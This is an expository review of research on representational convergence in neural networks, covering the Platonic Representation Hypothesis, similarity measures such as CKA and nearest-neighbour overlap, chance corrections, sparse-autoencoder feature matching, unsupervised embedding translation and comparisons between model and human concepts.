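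### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) began the debate by arguing that networks trained on different data and for different goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, a photograph of a dog and a sentence describing it are two shadows of the same scene. The paper gives three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations are suitable as the number of tasks grows (the multitask hypothesis), larger networks can express more solutions, and larger networks have a stronger bias towards simple solutions.

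"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared the representations of 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, and measured how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model did well on. Models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations, while the representations of weak models varied. Differences in training data could explain part of this, since many of the 78 models were trained on synthetic images.

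The second experiment used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. Language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) processed the captions, and vision models trained in five different ways processed the images. Huh and colleagues compared the layers of each language model with those of each vision model and kept the highest similarity score for each pair. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations of the captions resembled the vision models' representations of the images. Language models that matched the vision model DINOv2 more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

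The highest score was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or real disagreement. Agreement was higher for the vision model CLIP, but CLIP is not an independent test because it was trained on images together with their captions.

### Two ways to compare representations

Two networks usually have different numbers of units, so researchers can't match their activity unit by unit. Instead, they measure how similarly each network represents each pair of inputs, then compare these similarities between the networks. The table shows two imaginary models that represent each of six inputs with one number.

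| | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 6 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap, the measure behind the 0.16, is the share of an item's k closest neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over all items. With k = 1, the overlap is 1, because both models pair the cat with the dog, the car with the lorry and the apple with the pear. With k = 2, the cat's neighbours are the dog and the car in model A, but the dog and the apple in model B. The other five items also have one of their two neighbours in common, so the overlap is 0.5. The overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for n items, which is 0.2 for k = 1 and 0.4 for k = 2.

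Huh and colleagues used k = 10 with 1,024 items, so a chance score would be about 0.01. A score of 0.16 means the two models share an average of 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole arrangement. For each model, one subtracts the average position and multiplies the positions of every pair of items, which gives a table of similarities, K for one model and L for the other. Then

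CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The result is 1 if the two tables are proportional, so rotating or rescaling a representation makes no difference. When each item has only one number, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two rows of numbers. In the example, both rows average 5.5. After we subtract this average from each entry, the products of matching entries add up to 51.5 and the squares in each row add up to 101.5, so CKA is (51.5/101.5)², or about 0.26. The two models pair the items identically but arrange the pairs differently.

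Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They preferred to compare nearest neighbours because the precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The reason is sensible, but the trend would be stronger evidence if they had chosen the measure before seeing any results.

### How much similarity arises by chance?

Larger models can score higher even if they have nothing in common, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out. One cause is width. In a limited sample, unrelated quantities correlate by accident, and a layer whose activity varies in more directions offers more opportunities for this. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA that remains after shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the images:

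average CKA = √(P₁P₂) / (n − 1)

P₁ and P₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions of the two layers, roughly how many directions their activity spreads over. With 1,024 samples, two layers that each have 20 effective dimensions score 0.02 by chance, and two that each have 200 score 0.20. Gröger and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which each layer is pure noise and has eight times as many units as there are samples. Two such layers would score about 0.89 by this formula. The overlap between neighbours expected by chance doesn't depend on the layers' width.

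The other cause is depth, because a deeper model has more layers from which to pick the best match. Suppose the scores of unrelated layers average 0.050, with a standard deviation of 0.010, and follow a normal distribution. If the scores were independent, the best one would on average be:

| Layers in each model | Pairs of layers | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.060 |
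| 12 | 144 | 0.076 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 0.082 |
| 128 | 16,384 | 0.090 |

Plotting this column against model size would appear to show steady convergence, even though the models share nothing. Adjacent layers of a real network resemble each other, so the true inflation is smaller, but it still grows with depth. The inflation hardly affects neighbour overlap. With 1,024 samples, chance overlaps vary by only about 0.001, so even the highest overlap among 16,384 pairs would stay below 0.02.

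To correct for both causes, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions many times and repeat the whole procedure each time, including the choice of the best pair of layers. They take a threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed, and convert the real score s into

calibrated score = (s − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if s is below t.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to the original 1,024 image–caption pairs, using 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 combinations). It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement or even on the distances between neighbours. They call this the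 Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A comparison of video models with language models gave a similar result, although the neighbour trend appeared only with the larger video models.

The trend for CKA largely disappears, but a correlation of 0.45 remains. The finding that the neighbour trend survives is more secure, because chance contributes so little to that trend.

### Do models share distances as well as neighbours?

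Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Because they differ in both respects, the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences, using the same 204 combinations of models.

To compare global structure without comparing distances, they built each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network. They then counted the links that two models' trees share and applied the same shuffling correction. All 204 combinations shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally rose with model size. They concluded that relational structure, or which items are linked to which, converges globally as well as locally.

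But tree overlap mostly reflects local structure. In the example with six things, model A's tree links cat–dog, dog–car, car–lorry, lorry–apple and apple–pear, while model B's links cat–dog, dog–apple, apple–pear, pear–car and car–lorry. The trees share three of their five links, although the models arrange the three pairs differently. All three shared links join nearest neighbours, and every minimum spanning tree must contain such links. Shi and colleagues found that they made up about 88% of the links shared between real vision and language models. This explains why tree overlap and neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 in You and colleagues' data. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, overlapped more than chance in nearly all combinations of models. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size in BLOOMZ, the only language-model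 family for which they report a test. Trees therefore provide little evidence of global convergence.

To test distances, You and colleagues kept the shared links but gave each one less weight the more its length differed between the models. A smaller value of the parameter τ makes the test stricter. A 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.91 at τ = 1, to 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and to less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01.

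| Strictness (τ) | Neighbour overlap retained | Tree overlap retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores have to fall as the test gets stricter, so the decline alone doesn't show that geometry fails to converge. The neighbour figures are about what one would expect if the two models' distances differed by 17% on average, with many small mismatches and a few large ones. Whether 17% is a lot depends on how much the distances vary within each model, and they often vary little in representations with many dimensions. The rise in scores with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, which is more informative than the decline. A study by You and colleagues found the same pattern with a different definition of distance and in 143 combinations of video and language models.

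Two models could also put all the distances in the same order but stretch them differently, which would lower CKA without changing any neighbours. Shi and colleagues tested for this by fitting a curve that converts one model's distances into the other's. Typically, the best rising curve explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line. So the models differ mainly in irregular ways, not through a consistent stretching of distances.

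### Does the correction remove real convergence?

Shi and colleagues also argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend in CKA. The highest score and the highest chance level may come from different layers, as in these invented numbers:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Chance level for the best-scoring layers | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Highest chance level for any layers | 0.10 | 0.30 |
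| Calibrated against the highest chance level | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Calibrated against the layers' own chance level | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The similarity between the best-scoring layers has grown, but the calibrated score falls because the effective width of some other layer has increased. The threshold is still a reasonable test of whether any two layers match better than chance, but it is a poor baseline for measuring growth because it grows at its own rate.

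Shi and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models by measuring the trend in CKA within four families of language models. A trend of 1 means the score always rises with model size, and −1 means it always falls.

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
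| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. In all four families, the threshold closely followed the largest chance level, which the team could predict from each model's activity alone. When they chose the layers in advance, at the middle or end of each network, the direction of the corrected trend did not change in any family.

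The argument about the method is persuasive, but it doesn't establish that global structure converges. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Correcting each pair of layers before choosing the best one still reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to the team's prediction, so mixing up the layers is not the whole explanation. The team concludes only that global convergence remains an open question.

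One of their checks casts doubt on the neighbour trend as well. A few units in a transformer can have extremely large values, so Huh and colleagues capped the largest values before measuring distances. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with the cap, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it. Capping is defensible because a handful of units may otherwise dominate every distance, but a claim that models are converging on reality shouldn't depend on it. It would help to know how many other model families behave like BLOOMZ.

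One version of CKA avoids the dispute about thresholds by correcting for chance directly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) used it to compare 23 language models from five families. For each of 1,456 words, the paper computed the change in a layer's activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, then compared how these directions were arranged in different models. CKA between families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in the late layers, and shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. The models' fixed output vectors for the words already scored 0.64, so the late layers added 0.14.

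Global similarity between language models is therefore real and fairly high by this measure. Within model families, it rose by about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in size, but nearly all of that rise occurred below about a billion parameters. These models all learned from text, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis than agreement between text models and image models would be.

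### Agreement across millions of images

With only 1,024 images, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. The closest match to a photograph of a red sports car might be any other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million image–caption pairs, using the vision model DINOv2 and a language model with three billion parameters.

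| Neighbours compared | 1,024 pairs | 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

An overlap of 0.008 is thousands of times higher than chance, but it means that the models share, on average, less than 1% of their ten nearest neighbours. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues instead set k, the number of neighbours compared, to 1% of the collection's size, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew.

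Both results can be true, as an example with four animals shows. Suppose a vision model places the cat next to the lynx and the dog next to the wolf because they look alike, while a language model pairs the cat with the dog as pets and the lynx with the wolf as wild animals. Both models place all four far from any vehicle. The models then disagree about every animal's nearest neighbour (k = 1) but agree completely about its three nearest neighbours (k = 3), which are always the other three animals. In the original experiment, k was about 1% of the collection, which mostly tests for this broader kind of agreement.

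Shi and colleagues reply that the fall is at least partly due to scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among millions of items than among a thousand. They found that overlap fell similarly, from 0.091 to 0.0085, when they enlarged a different collection from 256 to 16,384 images. Overlap fell more slowly between pairs of vision models and barely at all between copies of one language model trained from different random starts. The two teams seem to disagree more about how to describe the data than about the data itself. The fall still shows that vision and language models organise fine detail differently, since identical representations would agree at every scale.

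The trend with capability also depends on scale. With a million pairs and k = 10, better language models no longer matched DINOv2 more closely, although the trend returned when k was 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues then tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 pairs. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the 2024 models predicted the newer models' agreement worse than guessing their average. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the old trend partly continued. The researchers kept the vision models fixed, so the result doesn't show what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

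Captions leave out much of what an image contains, which alone could explain the disagreement. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) presents a theorem that models trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both kinds depict the same world and the training pairs link the same states of it. Ordinary captions and images are far from meeting these conditions. A caption may name a car's model but not the direction it faces, so it fits many photographs.

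Huh and colleagues found that agreement rose with caption length. Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and found that agreement stopped rising at between 100 and 250 words. At that point, it was 83% to 92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% when measured by the rank correlation of all distances. Most of the agreement lay in the three strongest directions of variation, and including weaker ones lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.55.

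Agreement on broad categories matters more for the natural abstraction hypothesis than agreement on the exact order of photographs within them, because concepts such as "car" and "animal" are the kind of summary that Wentworth expects different learners to share. But broad agreement is less surprising, because almost any system that handles images or captions well has to separate cars from animals. Longer captions did not close the gap, which is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis unless the models are still too weak or the captions still omit important information.

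### Similar geometry is not a shared latent

If an item has the same neighbours in two models, any category made up of such neighbours is available in both. This supports the claim that models converge on some categories, but it doesn't show that either model represents the category as a separate variable or uses it to predict anything.

It also doesn't show that the category is a natural latent, because neighbour overlap and CKA compare whole inputs rather than parts of a single input. If every photograph in a collection had a code printed in one corner, and two models represented only that code, in the same way, their neighbour overlap and CKA would both be 1. But the code fails the redundancy condition for a natural latent, because the rest of the photograph gives no information about it.

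Two models can also share a natural latent and have a CKA score close to zero. Suppose each represents a gear by two numbers, its rotation speed and a detail that only that model records. If the details are independent of the speed and of each other, and each has three times the speed's standard deviation, CKA in a large sample is 1/(1 + 9²), or about 0.01. A simple probe could still read the speed perfectly from either model. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents doesn't restrict the distances between a latent's values, so a similarity score alone can't refute or confirm the hypothesis.

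Koepke and colleagues' data allow a rough check of mediation, with an image and its caption as the two parts and the ImageNet class as the candidate latent. If the class explained everything the image and caption share, vision and language models would not agree on distances within a class. Their agreement on these distances reached 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models. The class therefore fails mediation, which is unsurprising because each caption describes a particular photograph. This agreement also fits poorly with a sharp division between shared categories and unshared detail.

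An experimenter could extend this by adding details to the class, such as colour, setting or number of objects, until the agreement within each group disappears. A probe would then have to recover each detail from the image alone and from the caption alone. If a short list of details passed both checks, it would be a candidate natural latent, and the experimenter could test whether other models represent the same list.

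## Do separately trained models share individual concepts?

Two models can agree on which photographs are similar without either having a separate variable for "car". To find out whether they share individual concepts, researchers must match candidate concepts found inside each model. Some features recur almost exactly in separately trained networks, but many do not. However, the main tool for finding features also finds different ones when researchers run it twice on the same network.

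### Matching units one by one

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All four classified about 59% of test images correctly. They paired each unit in one network with the unit that had the most strongly correlated activity in the same layer of another network. Some pairs were almost perfectly correlated. But 17% of units in the first layer had no partner with a correlation above 0.5, and this share rose to 92% in the fourth layer before falling to 75% in the fifth.

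Two networks can represent the same concepts even when a unit in one has no match in the other. For example, one network might use six units to cover the variation among human faces and the other five, leaving at least one unit unmatched. To allow for this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units. In the second layer, which has 256 units, an average of 2.5 units predicted each one almost as well as all 256 did. Predictions for the third to fifth layers were poor even with every unit available, and the team couldn't tell whether the networks had learned different things or the fitting had failed.

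The nearly perfect pairs are some evidence that shared concepts form a discrete set, because single units would rarely match so well if the networks held the same information but divided it among their units arbitrarily. The matches could still come from the network design, since each unit sets its own negative values to zero, which may favour some ways of dividing the information over others.

### From units to features

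Many units respond to several unrelated things, so they make poor candidates for concepts. A network can also encode more features than it has units, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of possible activity and activating only a few at a time. Researchers try to recover these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the recorded activity h of one layer. In its usual form, which *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, it has two steps:

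z = f(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The encoder turns h into a much longer list z in which nearly all entries are zero. The decoder then adds up one fixed direction for each non-zero entry to get ĥ, an approximation of h. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ while keeping z sparse, either by penalizing the size of its entries (L1) or by keeping only the k largest (TopK). Each position in z is a candidate feature, and people label it by looking at the inputs that activate it most. However, reconstruction alone can't separate two features that always occur together (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

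### Matching features across language models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through pairs of language models and matched each feature in one model with the most strongly correlated feature in the other. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs whose top words had nothing in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained.

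They then tested whether the two models arrange the remaining features similarly. Their main measure, SVCCA, finds the weighted sums of coordinates in one space that correlate best with weighted sums in the other, then averages those correlations. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two of Google's open models, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Comparing the distances between features gave only 0.195, still far above chance.

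Scores also varied by topic. In two Pythia models, 24 emotion features scored 0.83 and 32 country features scored 0.72, while random pairings scored about 0.15. But country features in two Gemma models scored only 0.39, which was not significantly above chance.

The matches don't seem to come from the statistics of text alone, because autoencoders trained on a network with random weights had very little in common with those trained on the real one. But filtering removed most pairs before scoring, so the score of 0.70 applies only to a selected minority of features. The models were also similar, mostly from the same family and always with the same tokenizer.

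### One network, two sets of features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether sparse autoencoders learn the same features when only their random starting weights differ. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of a small Pythia model, using the same data in the same order. An algorithm then paired the features one to one to maximize their average similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

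Only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of each autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features still made sense to a reader. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

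Paulo and Belrose compared two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same frozen network, not two language models. Whatever concepts the network had were the same for both, so the disagreement can only come from the autoencoders and is not evidence against convergence between models.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network represents objects in ten colours and ten shapes by adding a direction for the colour to a direction for the shape. Twenty features describe every object, with two active at a time. An autoencoder with 29 features can make its code sparser by replacing "red" with ten features such as "red square" and "red circle". A second run might split blue instead, since nothing in the data favours either colour. The two runs would then share only 18 of their 29 features, although the network hasn't changed.

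Paulo and Belrose favour a similar explanation, that people can keep dividing activity into finer categories with no single correct stopping point. Their other results also suggest that the disagreement comes from the autoencoders. Agreement was lower for larger autoencoders, rose with longer training, and was higher with an L1 penalty than with TopK. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used L1 and fewer features found that more than 90% of features were shared.

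This instability weakens the evidence both for and against shared concepts. If two autoencoders disagree this much about one network, a missing match between two networks is weak evidence that the networks differ. Lan and colleagues found the same problem when they trained two autoencoders from different random starts on one Pythia model. The average score for the same layer was 0.376, well below the 0.70 they had found between two different Gemma models. They attribute the low score partly to training on only 100 million tokens, about 1% of the number used to train the better autoencoders.

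Agreement between features can also be an artefact of starting autoencoders from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose note that another team had used autoencoders with a shared seed to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 models. Lan and colleagues' Gemma 2 autoencoders came from the same collection, but their two models have layers of different widths, which should weaken any effect of the shared seed.

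The instability is a bigger problem for the claim that concepts form a discrete set. If a layer encoded a fixed list of features, a good autoencoder should return roughly the same list every time. Autoencoders haven't yet shown that such a list exists, though current ones may be too small or too poorly trained to find it. Most of the paired features were either very similar or nearly unrelated, with fewer in between. This is encouraging because a discrete set would produce such a gap, but the gap appeared within one model, so it can't show that different models have the same set.

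### Joining two networks

Stitching compares two networks without first finding their features. An experimenter takes the first half of network A and the second half of network B, freezes both, and trains a simple layer between them. If the combined network performs almost as well as B, B's later layers can use what A's earlier layers computed. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi used a layer of this kind in 2015. Li and colleagues compared their weighted sums to this layer, although they trained the sums to reproduce the other network's activity rather than to perform a task.

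A joining layer trained on the task may learn to send B any signal that produces the right answer, even one that B's own first half would never produce. Experimenters can check for this by comparing the signal with B's normal activity on the same input and by repeating the test with an untrained first half.

Even if stitching network A to network B worked perfectly, it would not show that they have the same concepts. If A represented a gear's speed and temperature and B represented their sum and difference, a linear joining layer could convert one pair into the other exactly. Stitching tests whether A holds the information B needs in an accessible form, so it can provide evidence of convergence but not of discrete concepts.

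### Translating without matched examples

Training a joining layer requires running the same inputs through both networks or knowing the right answers. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that learns to translate text embeddings from one model to another without either. A text embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that summarises a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Vec2vec learns from each model's embeddings of a million passages, with no passage in both sets.

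The task resembles aligning two unlabelled maps of a country that show different houses. No house appears on both maps, but someone could still rotate one until its towns and empty areas fit the other's. In vec2vec, small networks convert each model's embeddings into a common form and back again. During training, the translator has to satisfy several conditions at once:

- A second network, which learns to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, should fail to do so.
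- Translating an embedding to the other model and back should return the original.
- Converting an embedding to the common form and back to its own model should also return the original.
- Passages that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

In one test, dropping either the round-trip condition or the similarity condition reduced the share of passages translated correctly from 91% to about zero.

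Jha and colleagues scored each translation by comparing it with the target model's embeddings of 8,192 passages and checking whether the closest embedding was of the same passage. The table gives examples from the best and worst cases.

| Translation | Type of text | Correct passage is closest | Average rank of the correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | Wikipedia | 99% | 1.2 |
| GTR to E5 | Wikipedia | 84% | 2.9 |
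| Granite to GTR | Medical records | 60% | 23 |
| GTR to E5 | Medical records | 1% | 1,414 |
| Granite to CLIP | Wikipedia | 35% | 227 |
| GTE to CLIP | Wikipedia | 0% | 3,233 |

Excluding CLIP, the team tested 20 translations between models' embeddings on Wikipedia text. In the 14 translations between models with different base networks, the correct passage's embedding was closest to the translated one 82% to 100% of the time. The other six are weak tests because those models shared a base network and their embeddings already matched at least 99% of the time without translation. The cosine similarities that the paper emphasises are also less impressive than they look, because a baseline that found almost none of the correct passages equalled the method's average of 0.83 from GTR to E5.

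This is strong evidence that text models share more than a few broad categories, since the shape of the whole cloud of embeddings is enough to identify single passages. If the clouds were perfectly round, every rotation would fit equally well and the method couldn't work. But the method could align the clouds using shared dense regions or stretched directions just as well as separate concepts. The translator is also a nonlinear network with several layers, so it could map between models that divide the same information quite differently.

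The method's limits suggest that the models share less than the name "universal geometry" implies. Training was unstable, so the team ran it several times and kept the best attempt. All the models read text, but translation was much worse for CLIP, which had also learned from images. Translations of text from outside the training data often lost fine detail. When the two models had different base networks, the ten disease descriptions closest to a translated medical record included a correct diagnosis only 9% to 36% of the time, compared with 76% to 100% for the target model's own embeddings. Translation preserved the topics of tweets much better.

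### What might the shared part consist of?

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that models share a list of which attributes each object has. In their account, a model represents an object X as

f(X) = Σ Mᵢ(X)Aᵢ + noise

where the sum covers only the attributes that X has. The list of attributes is the same for every model, but the strength Mᵢ and direction Aᵢ of each attribute depend on the model.

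This would explain why models agree on neighbours more than on distances. Suppose a cat and a dog are both animals, furry and tame, while a wolf is an animal, furry and wild. If all attributes have equal strength and perpendicular directions, the cosine similarity is 1 between the cat and the dog and 0.67 between the cat and the wolf. In a model where "animal" has twice the strength, the cat-dog similarity is still 1, but the cat-wolf similarity rises to 0.83. The dog is still the cat's nearest neighbour, although the distance between the cat and the wolf has changed.

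To test the account, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 30 representations from text, image and mixed models. Each item's ten nearest neighbours usually matched better across models in the sparse codes than in the original representations, especially between text and images. With 100 neighbours out of 1,000 items, they matched worse in the sparse codes. The team attributes this to the agreement being local. That explanation fits their account but does not independently test it.

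Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more about common words than rare ones. Agreement fell as words became rarer, roughly in line with 1/√frequency, as it would if part of the disagreement were sampling noise. If so, more training data should reduce that part, but any real difference in concepts would remain.

These results don't show that the shared attributes are discrete. Bangachev and colleagues assume that an object either has an attribute or lacks it, and they don't compare this with the alternative that attributes vary by degree. The features their autoencoders learn could also depend on the random initialization, although neighbour overlap can be high even when individual features don't match.

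A better test would separate the instability of autoencoders from differences between models. An experimenter could train many autoencoders from different random starts on each of several language models, keep the features that recur in nearly every run on the same model, and measure how often these stable features have close partners in the other models. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features tend to recur, so the controls should be unstable features that are active as often as the stable ones. If models share a discrete set of concepts, most stable features should have close partners in other models, with few partial matches. If the stable features match no better than the controls, their stability probably reflects something particular to each model.

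## Do the concepts that models learn match human ones?

Models divide everyday objects into broadly the same categories as people, but they match people less well on colour, shape and which members of a category are typical. Finding a human concept in a model doesn't show that the model relies on it. A model could also rely on concepts that people lack, and a search for human concepts would miss them.

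### Picking the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person or model is given three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave this task to GPT-3.5, using short descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, using photographs. The 1,854 everyday objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. The researchers collected 4.7 million judgements from each model to compare with a similar number made by 12,340 people for an earlier study.

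A program then gives each object a list of weights on a set of dimensions, with no negative weights and as many zeros as possible. To find the similarity of two objects, it multiplies their weights on each dimension and adds up the products. Suppose the dimensions are "animal" and "transport", and the weights are (2, 0) for a cat, (1.5, 1) for a horse and (0, 2) for a car. The similarities are then 3 for cat and horse, 2 for horse and car, and 0 for cat and car. The odds of pairing two objects grow exponentially with their similarity, so the car is the odd one out with probability

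e³ / (e³ + e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.705

The cat is the odd one out 26% of the time and the horse 3.5%. The program adjusts the weights until its predictions fit the judgements, without any information about what the dimensions mean. People name the dimensions afterwards by looking at the objects with the largest weights.

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices that the dimensions predict (chance is 33%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
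| Highest possible score, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects assigned to the right category (chance is about 10%) | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions with a correlation above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |

The models have the same number of dimensions as people partly because Du and colleagues chose to keep 66 for each model, the number the earlier study had found for people. Predictions did stop improving at about 60 dimensions in all three cases, however. The standard for a match is also lenient, since two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. At a looser threshold of 0.2, people and both models shared 38 of the 66 dimensions.

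People had separate dimensions for red, white and black, which neither model had. The models had separate dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock, where people seem to use broader groups. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a related gap across about 4,442 word concepts in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Models trained only on language matched people on features unrelated to the senses and movement, but not on sensory and motor ones.

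Wentworth expects learners with different sensors to start with different concepts, so he would expect a text model to be weak on colour. But Gemini was given the photographs and still had no dimension for red. It may still have the concept, since an odd-one-out choice shows only what a system relies on for that comparison. Du and colleagues suggest that prompts emphasising an attribute such as "red" could bring the models' choices closer to human ones.

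A model's answers can also match human judgments of similarity more closely than its internal activity does. For the open model Qwen2-VL, similarities computed from its answers had a correlation of 0.70 with human ones, while those computed from its internal activity had a correlation of only 0.42. That activity came from the part of the model that processes images, so the language part may account for the difference. For Llama 3.1, a text model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. The descriptions given to the text models came from dictionaries and encyclopaedias, which often state an object's category. All these models had also learned from text that people wrote.

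### Categories, typical members and compression

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal representations of more than 40 language models with human categories from 1970s psychology experiments. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, and include ratings of how typical each item is of its category. The researchers grouped each model's representations with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every item to the nearest cluster centre. They scored how well the clusters matched the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

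The models averaged about 0.45 at the input layer and 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Even Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers, came close to the best scores of modern models. In one model the team tracked during training, most of the match appeared within the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps.

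Broad human categories are therefore easy to learn from text, and greater capability doesn't seem to bring models much closer to them. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable learners converge on human concepts. But the comparison doesn't isolate capability, because BERT learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, whereas most of the larger models learned to predict the next word.

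The match was weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues tested whether a model's representation of "robin" is closer than that of "penguin" to its representation of "bird". For most next-word models, the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.15 at the input layer, and BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best did worse on typicality. The test is crude because the representation of the word "bird" reflects how people use the word and need not lie at the centre of the model's representations of different birds.

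The study's main claim is about compression. It scores a set of categories C for items X by

L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to its category's centre)

The first term is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. For eight items, it is one bit if they form two groups of four and three bits if each has its own group. Larger groups lower this number, but their items are more spread out, which raises the second term. With β set to 1, the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" detail that helps them reason flexibly.

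The measurement can't support that conclusion, because the distances come from the model's representation and k-means chooses clusters that make those distances small. Suppose a model places four items at 0, 1, 4 and 5 on a line. Its clusters are {0, 1} and {4, 5}, with an average squared distance of 0.25 from their centers. If people group the items as {0, 4} and {1, 5}, the average is 4, although both groupings use one bit. The human grouping might be tighter if the distances were based on the similarities people perceive. The result confirms that people and models draw some boundaries differently, but it doesn't show which of them compresses more.

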